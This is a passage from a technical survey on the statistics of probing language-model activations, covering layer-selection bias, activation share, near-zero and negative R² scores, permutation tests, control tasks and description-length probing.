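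Even a few extra words in the prompt can affect how well a probe predicts. *Exploring Concreteness Through a Figurative Lens* (2026) predicted human ratings of how concrete a noun is from the last activation of a prompt. The predictions correlated with the ratings at about 0.98 when the noun came last, and at about 0.80 when several words followed it. For its experiments, the study then used the prompt with the highest correlation, so the 0.98 may be slightly too high.

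A full stop is a natural place to probe for facts about a whole sentence, such as whether it is true. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) points out that it is the earliest position at which the whole sentence is available, which would explain why Gurnee and Tegmark's probes did better on headlines with a full stop added. *LLM-Microscope* (2025) tried to reconstruct the preceding text from single activations, and found this easiest at punctuation and words like "the", and hardest at nouns and adjectives. But a full stop is not necessarily the best place to probe for a person's birthplace, because its activation also has to summarise the rest of the sentence.

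Models also differ in how much they rely on punctuation. *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025) set activations to zero while models answered questions. In layers 7 to 11 of GPT-2, performance stayed high when only the full stops and question marks kept their activations, and collapsed when only those tokens were zeroed. In Gemma, punctuation alone was sufficient at layers 12, 15 and 17, but it was not both sufficient and necessary at any layer.

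### Why the best layer scores too high

Suppose that no layer contains any information about a fact, and that the score is one that averages zero in this case, such as a correlation. Each layer's score is then pure noise with some standard error $s$. If the scores of 32 layers are independent and normally distributed, the largest is on average

$$2.07\, s$$

above zero. With a standard error of 0.03, the best layer would score about 0.06. A significance test that wrongly accepts 5% of noise at a single layer would accept at least one of the 32 layers 81% of the time.

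Real layers are not independent. Neighbouring layers share most of the residual stream, and all the probes are tested on the same items. If every pair of scores has correlation $r$, each score is the sum of a part that all layers share and a part of its own. Choosing the best layer can only take advantage of the second part, so the average maximum falls to

$$2.07\, s\, \sqrt{1-r}$$

For $r = 0.9$ this is $0.65\,s$, or about 0.02 instead of 0.06. The formula is only a guide, because distant layers are usually less correlated than neighbouring ones.

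Where it has been measured in language models, the inflation from selection is often small. In *Character Information in Language Models* (2026), the best of twelve layers gave an accuracy only 0.001 to 0.019 higher than a layer chosen on separate data, depending on the task. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) found a bias of at most 0.010 in its hallucination probes.

Choosing the layer on the test data can inflate scores much more elsewhere. In *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), which tested models of brain recordings, it raised the peak score by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in the worst of 36 cases. In nine cases, an intermediate layer seemed to beat the model's output only because of this choice. Inflation of 0.02 hardly matters for a probe that scores 0.88, but it could account for most of a score of 0.03.

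### Three remedies

The simplest remedy is to fix the layer in advance. *Context Is King* (2026) probed every model 75% of the way through its layers, then checked this choice by probing every layer in two of them. In one, the fixed layer scored 0.86 and the best layer 0.88. In the other, the scores were 0.80 and 0.91, so a fixed layer can understate how much a probe can recover.

Choosing the layer on a separate validation set also works, but the test set can easily influence the choice slightly. Bhandari and colleagues chose the layer for their truth probes by validation score, but considered only layers whose results on the trivia test set were significant. This does not affect their main results, which come from two other datasets.

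The third option is to correct for having picked the highest score across layers. The Bonferroni correction does this by dividing the significance threshold by the number of layers. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), which looked for signs that a question leaves out necessary information, applied it to its weakest main result, an AUROC of 0.686 on 423 examples. That result was about 7.2 standard errors above chance and passed easily. But the correction only tests whether there is a signal, and does not lower the inflated score.

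The Bonferroni correction is also stricter than necessary when layers are correlated. A permutation test avoids this by shuffling the labels, repeating the entire search, and recording the highest score each time. The highest score with the real labels must then exceed most of these recorded scores.

### A validation set with a weak signal

Validation only helps choose a layer if the validation scores differ enough between layers. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) trained linear probes on Llama 3.1 8B to pick the correct answer from several candidates. The study chose each probe's layer using held-out questions from the benchmark the probe was trained on. For all six benchmarks, the chosen layer was between 13 and 16, out of 32.

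When it instead chose the layer by performance on a single factual benchmark, the choice shifted to layers 9 to 13. The probes transferred poorly to these benchmarks, with accuracies of 28 to 46% against 25% for guessing, so noise could easily determine which layer scored highest.

Probes trained directly on the factual benchmarks peaked at layers 12 to 16, although the study tested only six layers. This suggests that factual correctness does not become readable earlier than sound reasoning. For its own detector, the study used a window of layers fixed in advance.

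### A search over 1,089 locations

Selection matters more when there are more places to search. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) searched 1,089 locations in Mistral-7B: 33 points along the residual stream, 1,024 attention heads and 32 MLP outputs. The prompts described demographic groups, such as Democrats aged 18 to 29. Each location's score was the correlation between the distances separating the groups' activations and the distances separating their answers in real surveys. The same selection problem applies to this score, although it isn't one of the three variance figures.

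Robbani first estimated how high the best head could score by chance. When Robbani shuffled the groups' labels, the 95th percentile of the best head's score was between 0.34 and 0.46, depending on the pair of attributes. With the real labels, the best score was higher than this for all six pairs, but it still overstated the match. For age and party, the best head scored 0.74 when Robbani chose and scored it on the same data, but 0.59 to 0.63 when the two steps used different prompts or different groups. For race and religion, the score fell from 0.45 to between 0.21 and 0.32.

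Comparing the best of 1,024 heads with the best of 33 residual-stream activations would favour the heads, so Robbani used the same held-out selection for both. Single heads still scored higher for five of the six pairs. For religion and party, for example, they scored 0.44 and the residual stream 0.17. For education and income, the residual stream scored slightly higher (0.54 against 0.51). Random projections of the residual stream, equal to the heads in number and width, did about as well as the full stream, so the heads' advantage does not come from having more candidates or fewer dimensions.

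A more likely explanation is that the residual stream dilutes the relevant signal, because it adds up the outputs of all heads and MLPs. The distance between two activations includes every direction in which they differ, including those unrelated to demographics. A trained probe can give irrelevant directions a weight of zero, so heads may have a smaller advantage when the probe is trained. In Popovič and Färber's experiment, trained probes on individual heads did beat probes on the full attention state, which were 75 to 87% accurate, but five training examples per relation may be too few to learn which directions to ignore.

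### A layer frozen before the test

Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, took stricter precautions. Eftekharizadeh asked whether a model's explanation of its answer draws on a hint that had influenced the answer. The hint, included in each prompt, was a statement that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. Eftekharizadeh divided the questions into development, selection and test sets, chose the layer on the development set without considering the effects of interventions, froze it, and analysed the test set once.

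The criterion, which resembled an activation share, measured how well the named options accounted for the difference in activations between two prompts that differed only in the option. On the test set, its value was 0.94 at layer 3 of Qwen3-1.7B and 0.96 at layer 2 of Llama-3.2-3B.

These are very early layers, and Eftekharizadeh notes that the criterion selects the layer where the model encodes the option most literally. The procedure prevents an inflated score, but it can't ensure that the chosen layer is the one that matters for the explanation. A probe for nationality could do best at a layer that mostly reflects the spelling of names.

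### Activation share from layer to layer

Activation share can change between layers even if the encoding of the fact does not. Suppose that an employer accounts for 4 units of variance out of a total of 40, for a share of 10%. If later layers leave the employer's contribution alone but add other content until the total is 740, the share drops to 0.5%. A probe can still read the employer equally well if the new content lies along other directions. (If the model multiplied everything by the same factor, the share would stay at 10%.)

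The residual stream does grow in this way. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) gives a simple reason. If each of $L$ layers adds an independent random vector $h_l$ of length 1, then on average

$$\lVert h_1 + \dots + h_L \rVert^2 = L$$

The stream's length is then about $\sqrt{L}$, and the next layer has to write a vector of similar length to change it much. This makes the stream grow even faster.

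*Intrinsic Structure* (2026) found that length grew by a factor of 4.3 in GPT-2 small, 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B and 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base over the layers it analysed. *LayerRoPE* (2026) reports that length often increases by several orders of magnitude from the starting vectors to the final layers. If variance grew with the square of length, a factor of 4.3 would multiply it by about 18.5, as in the example's increase from 40 to 740. The real increase in variance could be smaller or larger, because length also includes the average activation, which is the same for every item and so doesn't count towards variance.

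A few dimensions with very large values can distort the share even more. Li and Subramani found values of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, while the largest values in Llama-3-8B and OLMo reached only 30 to 40, in the final layers. In the middle layers of models with such extreme values, one or two principal components explained 50 to 90% of the variance, while models without extreme values needed hundreds.

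Suppose one component unrelated to employers accounts for 80% of the variance. Employers can then account for at most the remaining 20%, and if they account for a tenth of that, their activation share is 2%. If the large component disappears in a later layer, their share rises to 10% without any change in how the model encodes employers.

Something similar may happen in real models. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the extreme values persist through the middle layers and diminish in the final ones. They occur in a few fixed dimensions, mainly at the start of the text and at tokens with little meaning, such as full stops. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (Chakraborty, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) measured how evenly variance is spread over the principal components and found that evenness reached a low point in the middle layers of all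 eight models tested.

An extreme value that is identical for every name adds nothing to the variance, so how much extreme values affect a study depends on its items and token. Researchers who report an activation share should check how much of the total variance comes from the few largest components at that layer and token. Without this check, someone comparing shares across layers could easily mistake a change in the total variance for a change in the variance due to the fact.

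### Truth directions that reverse during a conversation

Most of the probes described so far were trained on short prompts. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether truth probes still work after a longer exchange. They gave Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions, each with both answers, and trained a probe to tell from the activation at the "Yes" or "No" token whether the answer was factual.

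In a warm-up experiment, the probe was trained on basic questions with no preceding text. The questions were then placed after a short conversation in which the user declares "opposite day" and the model gives two wrong answers. By the end of that conversation, the probe scored false answers as more factual than true ones.

The probe might simply have learned which answer the model was supposed to give. Lampinen and colleagues therefore included opposite-day prompts in the training data for the main experiments, with the labels still based on the facts. They measured the new probe's performance by a margin,

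$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \big[\phi(q_i, a_i^+) - \phi(q_i, a_i^-)\big],$$

where $\phi$ is the probe's score before conversion to a probability, and $a_i^+$ and $a_i^-$ are the factual and non-factual answers to question $q_i$. A negative margin means that the probe tends to prefer the wrong answers.

They then replayed two existing conversations to the model. In one, a model discusses its own consciousness, and in the other it describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. The margin became negative in both cases for questions related to the conversation, but stayed roughly the same for basic science questions.

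The model's own answers also changed, with accuracy falling from 77.8% to zero on the chakra questions but only from 99% to 95% on general factual questions.

Lampinen and colleagues chose the layer where the probe worked best on basic questions, including after the conversations being tested, so the probe's stability on those questions is partly a result of that choice. They did not choose the layer to show the reversal, which also appeared across the later layers, starting about a third of the way through the network.

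Lampinen and colleagues attribute the changes to role-play, which suggests that the probe partly measures what the current character would assert. The reversal therefore does not necessarily mean that the model's beliefs about the facts have changed. When two copies of a model argued, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the margin swung back and forth with the speaker. Science-fiction stories that were clearly fictional had a much weaker effect. The effect of context was somewhat weaker in the 12B model and small in the 4B one.

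A truth probe that scores well on short prompts may still fail in a long conversation. It can be wrong with high confidence about the topic under discussion, and testing it on unrelated basic questions would not reveal these errors. Researchers need to test it on questions about that topic at several points in the conversation.

Lampinen and colleagues' evidence comes from a few conversations, many chosen to be dramatic, and asking the question may itself have affected the role the model was playing. They also tested only probes that judge given answers, so we don't know whether a content probe for birthplaces would fail in the same way. Later text cannot change the activation at an earlier mention of a name, but if the name comes up again, its new activation can depend on the whole conversation so far. Gurnee and Tegmark's probes scored lower when names followed just ten random tokens, so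 content probes need testing in longer contexts too.

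## Scores near zero: noise, penalties and unstable ratios

A probe may score only 0.02 if it reads the wrong layer or a name that comes late in a long conversation. To tell whether that is a weak signal or none, we need to know what the same procedure scores when the activations contain nothing about the fact. This no-signal value is often not zero. For an unpenalised probe with 4,096 inputs and 10,000 training entities, it is about 0.41 on the training set and about −0.69 on new entities. A near-floor score is one too close to its no-signal value to distinguish from noise.

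### Variance explained by chance

Suppose we replace the true latitudes of $n$ places with random numbers, fit ordinary least squares on $k$ activation dimensions, and score the probe on its own training data. For normally distributed errors, *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) derives the full distribution of the score, which gives the average on the right:

$$R^2 \sim \text{Beta}\!\left(\frac{k}{2},\ \frac{n-k-1}{2}\right), \qquad \mathbb{E}[R^2] = \frac{k}{n-1}$$

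After we subtract their mean, the $n$ labels form a vector with $n-1$ free dimensions, and a probe on $k$ activation dimensions can match the part of that vector that lies in $k$ of them. A random vector has, on average, an equal share of its squared length in each dimension. With 4,096 activation dimensions and 10,000 entities, the probe therefore explains on average 4,096/9,999, or about 0.41, of the variance in random labels. The standard deviation is only 0.007, so repeating the experiment with new random labels would give almost the same score, and a reader could easily mistake that consistency for evidence that the activations encode the labels.

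Adjusted R² corrects for this. *Devil in the details*, a paper on regression in ecology, gives the formula:

$$R^2_{\text{adj}} = 1 - (1-R^2)\,\frac{n-1}{n-k-1}$$

The correction reduces a score of 0.41 to zero. It is valid only for ordinary least squares, and it fails when there are as many dimensions as entities, because the fit is then perfect whatever the labels are.

Activation share has the same problem, although the regression runs the other way. Manage, Accorsi and colleagues (2026), in *Effect-Size Estimation and Confounding-Aware Permutations for PERMANOVA*, studied a test that biologists use to compare groups of samples on many measurements at once. If $n$ samples fall into $g$ groups that do not really differ, the groups still explain on average

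$$\frac{g-1}{n-1}$$

of the variance, however many measurements there are. A relation with 50 possible objects needs 49 indicator variables, each of which is 1 for entities with one particular object and 0 for the rest. With 500 entities, its activation share from nothing is 49/499, or about 9.8%. A yes-or-no fact about the same entities gets 0.2%. Uncorrected shares therefore favour relations with many objects. (The formula also gives the fifth of the variance that random birth cities would have explained in Massoli and colleagues' study, since 199/999 is 0.2.)

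A wider residual stream does not lower this average, but it can reduce the scatter around it. Manage and colleagues' formula gives a standard deviation of 0.0003 in the 50-object example if the activations vary equally along 4,096 independent directions, but closer to 0.006 if about ten directions hold nearly all the variance. A share of 10.5% would be overwhelming evidence in the first case and no evidence in the second, so measuring the scatter by shuffling the labels is safer than assuming it.

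### Negative scores on held-out entities

Chance patterns in the training set do not recur in new entities, so they do not inflate held-out scores, though these scores can fall below zero. Hawinkel, Waegeman and Maere (2023) define the held-out score in *The out-of-sample $R^2$* as a comparison between the fitted model and a predictor that always gives the training average.

Without a penalty, a probe that finds no signal does much worse than the average, because its weights add noise to every prediction. For normally distributed activations, its held-out score is typically around

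$$-\frac{k}{n-k-2}$$

which is −0.69 for 4,096 dimensions and 10,000 training entities.

A negative score can also hide a real signal. Suppose the best possible linear probe, fitted on unlimited data, would have a decoding R² of 0.3. An unpenalised probe fitted on 10,000 entities would still score about −0.19 on new ones. To reach zero, the best possible score would have to be 0.41, which is also what the unpenalised probe would score on its training set if there were no signal at all. A held-out score therefore depends on the fitting procedure and the size of the training set, as well as on the activations.

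Researchers often replace negative estimates with zero, since a negative share of variance makes no sense. Okada (2016), in *Negative estimate of variance-accounted-for effect size*, tested this practice on a million simulated samples per condition. When a factor truly explained 1% of the variance and each sample had 20 observations, 55% of the estimates were negative, and setting them to zero raised the average estimate to almost 6%. The average was still three times the true value with 40 observations and 1.9 times with 80. These estimates came from the full sample, with a correction for chance, but setting negative held-out scores to zero raises their average for the same reason.

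Clipping negative scores to zero removes downward errors but keeps upward ones. If thirty relations have no signal and their scores scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 0.02, the plain average will be close to zero. After clipping, the expected average is 0.008, and adding more relations doesn't bring it down. Okada recommends reporting negative values as they are, even though zero may be the most plausible true value, and *How High Is 0.6?* follows this rule for its probes.

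When negative scores are kept, a single extreme one can dominate the average. Kutluozen and colleagues, for example, got a score of −58.8 when they moved a probe to another drawing style. In such a case it is better to find out what went wrong with the probe, or to report a median alongside the individual scores.

### What the penalty does to weak scores

A ridge penalty prevents most large negative scores by shrinking the weights. When there is no signal, cross-validation tends to pick a heavy penalty, and the probe predicts close to the average for every item. *ExplainIt!* (2019), which describes a system for tracing faults from time series, includes a simulation with 1,000 items and 500 unrelated predictors. Ordinary least squares would explain half of the variance in its training data, but the score of a ridge regression with a cross-validated penalty stayed near zero.

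The same shrinkage can push a real signal towards zero. Kutluozen and colleagues measured the decoding R² of object positions in an image network, DINOv3, and in an untrained copy, first with the same penalty for both and then with a cross-validated one:

| Network | Fixed penalty | Cross-validated penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Untrained | 0.33 | 0.66 |
| Difference | 0.55 | 0.25 |

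More than half of the apparent benefit of pretraining came from the choice of penalty. The untrained network's activations had 14 to 29 times less variance, so the fixed penalty of 1 shrank their contributions much more. Under the ridge formula, a component with $d_j^2 = 1$ keeps half of its contribution, while one with a twentieth of that variance keeps about 5%.

Activation share hardly depended on this choice, changing by at most 0.004 for DINOv3. The reverse regression used only the 12 coordinates as predictors and was trained on 5,000 images, so it barely needed a penalty.

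The same difficulty arises between layers of a language model, because activations in the residual stream grow larger with depth. A fixed penalty would suppress scores at early layers more than at late ones, so part of a rise in scores with depth could be an artefact. A score near zero at an early layer is hard to interpret unless the researcher tuned the penalty for that layer and reports the value chosen.

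### Ratios of small numbers

Normalised shares, which divide one fact's R² by the sum over several facts, become very unstable near zero. Here are two invented pairs of fact groups, each with the same ratio between the scores and an uncertainty of 0.01 on every score:

| First group's R² | Second group's R² | Lowest share for the first | Measured share | Highest share for the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
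| 0.60 ± 0.01 | 0.30 ± 0.01 | 66% | 67% | 68% |
| 0.02 ± 0.01 | 0.01 ± 0.01 | 33% | 67% | 100% |

In the second row, the share is lowest if the true scores are 0.01 for the first group and 0.02 for the second, and highest if they are 0.03 and 0. The second group could therefore be twice as readable as the first, or not readable at all. A bar chart of the two measured shares would look the same for both rows.

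If the uncertainty of 0.01 is a standard error, even the range from 33% to 100% is too narrow, because true values often lie more than one standard error away. Held-out scores can also be negative, which can make the share meaningless. If the second group had scored −0.01, the first group's share would be 0.02/0.01, or 200%. Clipping the negative score to zero would give a share of 100% and hide the problem.

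Claims that a score "doubled" have the same weakness. A rise in R² from 0.01 to 0.02 between two checkpoints of a model could easily be noise, because the difference of 0.01 has a standard error of 0.014 if the errors are independent. The improvement is also tiny, since the probe's typical error falls only from 99.5% to 99.0% of the standard deviation of the labels. A rise from 0.30 to 0.60 is also a doubling, but it cuts the typical error from 84% to 63%. For scores near zero, a difference with a confidence interval is more informative than a ratio.

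### Shuffled labels

Formulas for the no-signal value rest on assumptions about the activations that may not hold. A permutation test estimates it from the data instead, by refitting and rescoring the probe many times with shuffled labels. *Excess Separability* (2026), which probes the residual stream for signs that a model saw a benchmark during training, computes the p-value from $B$ shuffles as

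$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of shuffles that score at least as high as the real labels}}{1 + B}$$

With 200 shuffles, the smallest possible value is 1/201, or about 0.005.

The shuffled runs have to repeat everything the researcher did with the real labels. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) refits its probe with the same number of principal components and the same ridge penalty, then scores it on correctly labelled test data. *Testing for no effect in regression problems* (2023) also keeps tuning parameters fixed across shuffles. This saves time, but it slightly favours the real labels if the researcher used them to choose the penalty. For a near-floor score, it is safer to choose the penalty again in every shuffle.

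The same goes for the choice of layer. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) shuffled the labels of truth probes for medical answers and got an average AUROC of 0.488 over all layers, but up to 0.622 at the best layer. The real probes scored 0.71 to 0.77, above both figures, so the conclusion holds. But a real best-layer score of 0.60 would have looked like a signal compared with the 0.488 average, even though it is lower than the best-layer score with shuffled labels.

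The shuffle should keep related items together. Manage and colleagues discuss studies that take several samples from each infant to test whether the type of birth, which is fixed for each infant, affects the samples. Shuffling individual samples produces too many false positives, because samples from one infant resemble each other whatever the type of birth. A study with several prompts about each person should likewise shuffle employers between people, not between prompts.

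Passing the test shows only that the score is unlikely to be noise. The signal could still come from the spelling of the names, or be too small to matter. *Testing for no effect in regression problems* warns that a model that passes with a small R² just above the threshold may still predict poorly. Shuffling adds little information when scores are high. In *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems*, R² for relations such as country and capital was close to 1 with the correct answers and close to 0 with shuffled ones.

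### Intervals and the smallest detectable score

A bootstrap interval shows how much a score depends on which entities are in the test set. The researcher draws a new test set of the same size from the old one, with repeats allowed, and recomputes R², perhaps a thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. The researcher has to resample entities, not prompts, for the same reason as above. When two fact groups are tested on the same people, using the same resampled people for both scores each time also accounts for errors that the groups share.

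For a small R² and a probe whose predictions are on the right scale, the standard error is roughly

$$2\sqrt{\frac{R^2}{m}}$$

where $m$ is the number of test entities. A score of 0.01 on 400 entities has a standard error of about 0.01, as in the invented example, and it takes 10,000 entities to bring this down to 0.002. A few extreme values, like Nairobi among the five cities, can make the real uncertainty much larger.

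This simple bootstrap keeps the fitted probe fixed, so it leaves out the variation from training on different entities. *Excess Separability* points out that a permutation test includes the variance of the fit, because it refits the probe to every set of shuffled labels. Hawinkel and colleagues include this variance in their standard error by repeating the cross-validation.

The smallest detectable score is the smallest true score that a study would detect with some chosen probability, usually 80%. If measured scores are normally distributed around the true score with standard error $s$, a one-sided test at the 5% level requires a measured score above $1.64\,s$. The true score has to be about $2.5\,s$ for the measured score to exceed that threshold 80% of the time. With $s = 0.01$, the smallest detectable score is about 0.025, so the two fact groups with scores of 0.02 and 0.01 would not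 be reliably detectable.

A researcher can also measure the detection limit directly by planting a signal. They create an artificial label by taking a weighted sum of the real activations and adding enough noise to give the label a known R², then run the entire procedure on it. The limit is the smallest R² that the procedure detects in 80% of runs. Planting signals along both high-variance and low-variance directions is useful because ridge regression suppresses the low-variance ones, so the limit there could be much higher.

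Failing to reject zero does not show that the true value is small. Showing that requires a reversed test, in which the null hypothesis is that the predictors explain at least a share $\Delta$ of the variance. *Can we disregard the whole model?* (2019) presents such a test, and Campbell (2020), in *A non-inferiority test for R-squared with random regressors*, extends it to predictors that vary from sample to sample, as activations do. Both apply to ordinary least squares on the full dataset. With 4,096 dimensions and 10,000 entities, a training R² of 0.41 may look moderate, but it would be enough to reject a true value above roughly 0.02, which is good evidence that a linear probe could explain almost none of the variance.

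### A probe with 8,192 inputs and 100 examples

*From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) describes a probe with about 82 times as many inputs as examples, an extreme case that required guarding against noise. Llama 3.3 70B received 100 requests that mildly conflicted with common values, and it responded to 42 of them by asking for clarification instead of answering. The probe had to predict this from the activation at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. This behavior is not a learned fact, but probes for learned facts face the same statistical problem.

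Jalal-Kamali used each fifth of the prompts in turn as the test set and chose the penalty by a second round of cross-validation within the other four fifths. Jalal-Kamali tested every fourth of the model's 80 layers, and for each one then shuffled the labels and reran this whole procedure 200 times. The score was balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for the two kinds of response, where chance is 0.5.

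Accuracy was 0.63 at layer 0 and 0.74 at layer 20, and levelled off at 0.83 to 0.87 from layer 36. From layer 16 onward, accuracy was higher with the real labels than in any of the 200 shuffles. Because the study tested 20 layers, a Bonferroni correction would raise the smallest possible p-value from 0.005 to 0.1, so 200 shuffles are too few for any layer to pass the corrected test. Recording the best layer's score in each shuffle, as *Excess Separability* does, would avoid this problem without more shuffles.

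Layer 0's accuracy of 0.63 is close to chance. If the 100 predictions were independent, the standard error would be about 0.05, and 0.63 would be 2.6 standard errors above chance. However, Jalal-Kamali reports only that layers from 4 onward beat their shuffled scores, so layer 0 presumably did not. Cross-validated predictions are not independent, because the probes share most of their training examples, so scores vary more than this standard error suggests. Even with independent predictions, the true accuracy would have to be about 0.63 for the study to detect a signal four times out of five. The study could easily miss a real signal that gave 60% accuracy, so the layer 0 result does not show that the early activations lack the information.

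### Undetected, with a bound

A paper should report a score near zero as undetected and give the largest value consistent with the data. For example, an invented study of employers might report: "We detected no linear signal at layer 20, on the last token of the name. Decoding R² was 0.004 (95% interval −0.002 to 0.010), with 8,000 people in the training set and 2,000 in the test set. The procedure detects a planted R² of 0.02 in 80% of runs."

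This result makes it unlikely that a probe trained the same way on more people from the same population would score 0.1, unless the employers lie along directions that the penalty suppresses. There could still be a weak signal of 0.01, a signal that only a nonlinear probe could read, or a clear signal at another layer or token, so the result does not show that the model doesn't represent employers. If the study also compares several relations, it should report the score and interval for employers separately and leave them out of any normalised share.

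## What the input and the probe contribute to the score

A probe can score well above its no-signal value even when the language model contributes little. The probe trains on thousands of labelled examples and may learn part of the task from them, and the answer may be predictable from the text of the prompt alone. For example, a predictor that sees only the spelling of New York City place names locates them more accurately than a linear probe on Llama-2 7B does.

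### Control tasks

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure how much the probe contributes to the score. Their probes used the activations of ELMo, an early language model, to label the part of speech of each word in a sentence.

Their control task keeps the sentences but replaces the true tags with random ones. Every word in the vocabulary gets one of 45 tags at random and keeps it in every sentence, so "river" might always count as a preposition. ELMo cannot have learned these tags, which means that a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real tags minus the accuracy on the random ones:

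| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The widest probe memorised nearly the whole random dictionary, so its extra 0.1 points on the real tags could easily come from its capacity. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggested that a probe can recognise individual words more easily from the first layer, which helps it guess their tags.

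This explanation implies that accuracy on random tags depends on the representation as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raised the same point as an objection. Its method, which elicits the tags through prompts, reached 74.5% accuracy on random tags, only 19.8 points below its accuracy on real ones. Measured by that gap, it was the least selective method in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

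Control tasks have a more basic limitation for learned facts. Hewitt and Liang note that a probe can beat chance on random tags only for test words that also occur in its training set. A content probe is tested on new names, and the random latitudes of other cities give no information about Oslo's. The control task is therefore equivalent to the shuffled-label test for noise. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* used it in this form, shuffling the coordinates ten times and reporting how far the error on the real coordinates fell below the average error on the shuffled ones.

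A control task is more informative if its random labels follow a shortcut that the training and test sets share. To test whether country membership alone could explain a probe's score, a researcher could assign each country a random point on the globe and label all its places with that point's coordinates. If the probe learned these coordinates as well as the real ones, country membership would be enough to explain its score.

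*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used controls of this type for position. Its probes predicted which activations from a model's written reasoning would lead to success when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so one control shuffled the real labels only among activations at the same position. The real probes beat this control by an average of 0.284 AUROC in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B. Position alone therefore could not explain the probes' performance.

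A probe can be highly selective even if the representation doesn't encode the target property. For example, a probe that identifies French towns by the endings of their names will predict real latitudes fairly well and random ones not at all, though it uses only spelling. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, therefore goes too far in treating high selectivity as a sign that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property".

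### Mutual information and ease of extraction

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the preference for simple probes altogether. They define the goal of probing as estimating mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing the activation $R$ reduces our uncertainty about the label $T$:

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

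$H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the label before we know the activation, and $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains once we know it. The difference between them is the mutual information between the label and the activation. Any probe gives a lower bound on this difference, and a better probe gives a tighter bound, so researchers should use the best probe they can train.

However, this definition leads to an awkward result. Processing a sentence $S$ cannot add information about its label, so

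$$I(T; f(S)) \le I(T; S)$$

for any network $f$. If different sentences always produce different activations, no information gets lost either, and the two sides are equal. The activations then contain exactly as much information about grammar as the raw text.

Suppose everyone in a dataset has a unique name and one of 200 equally common birth cities. The name determines the city, so it carries all 7.64 bits of information about the city. The activations of an untrained network carry the same 7.64 bits, as long as the network gives different names different activations. Mutual information therefore cannot show whether a model has learned where anyone was born.

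Pimentel and colleagues acknowledged the obvious reply that a trained model makes information easier to extract. They called for a rigorous definition of ease, and their own estimates illustrate why one is needed. They compared a multilingual version of BERT with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context. On part-of-speech tags, BERT gave higher estimates in only five of eleven languages. In most of the others, the estimated gain was negative. The true gain cannot be negative, and these estimates reflect how hard it was to train the probes on limited data.

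They also object to selectivity because it penalises memorisation, which is an important part of knowing a language. A probe for learned facts is meant to detect what the language model has memorised. If the probe itself has memorised who works where, its score is not evidence about the model.

### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed a way to measure ease of extraction. Imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. She sends a small first block without using a probe. Both of them then train the same probe on that block and use its predictions to compress the next one, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue until Bob has all the labels. For $K$ categories and blocks that end at items $t_1, t_2, \dots$,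 the total length is

$$L = t_1 \log_2 K \;-\; \sum_i \log_2 p_i\big(y_{t_i+1}, \dots, y_{t_{i+1}}\big)$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that a probe trained on the first $t_i$ items gives to the correct labels of the next block.

In an invented example, 1,000 people work for four equally common employers. Encoding the labels without a probe takes 2 bits each, or 2,000 bits in total. The blocks end at the 100th, 200th, 400th and 1,000th person. For model A, the probe gives the right employer a probability of 0.5 after training on 100 people and 0.8 from 200 onwards. For model B, the probability is still 0.25, the chance level, after 200 people and reaches 0.5 after 400.

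| People | Bits for model A | Bits for model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 200 | 200 |
| 101–200 | 100 | 200 |
| 201–400 | 64 | 400 |
| 401–1,000 | 193 | 600 |
| Total | 557 | 1,400 |

Even if both probes reached the same accuracy after training on all 1,000 people, the code lengths would show that employers are much easier to learn from model A's activations.

Voita and Titov measured code length for Hewitt and Liang's tags. On ELMo's context-free word vectors, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones (96.3% against 93.7%), but the random tags took 302 kilobits to send and the real ones took 173. Accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight of ten probe settings, while code length was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

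A second version of the method counts the bits needed to send the probe's weights and removes unnecessary units during training. Probes for real tags shrank to 33 to 75 units in each hidden layer, while those for random tags kept 137 to 481. Researchers still use the method. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a form that updates the probe after every example.

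Code length suits learned facts better than selectivity does, because every new block can consist of new names. But it does not show why a fact was easy for the probe to learn. If surnames indicate nationality, a probe can learn the pattern from a few hundred people, and the code will be short whether or not the model has learned anything about those people.

### Conditional probing

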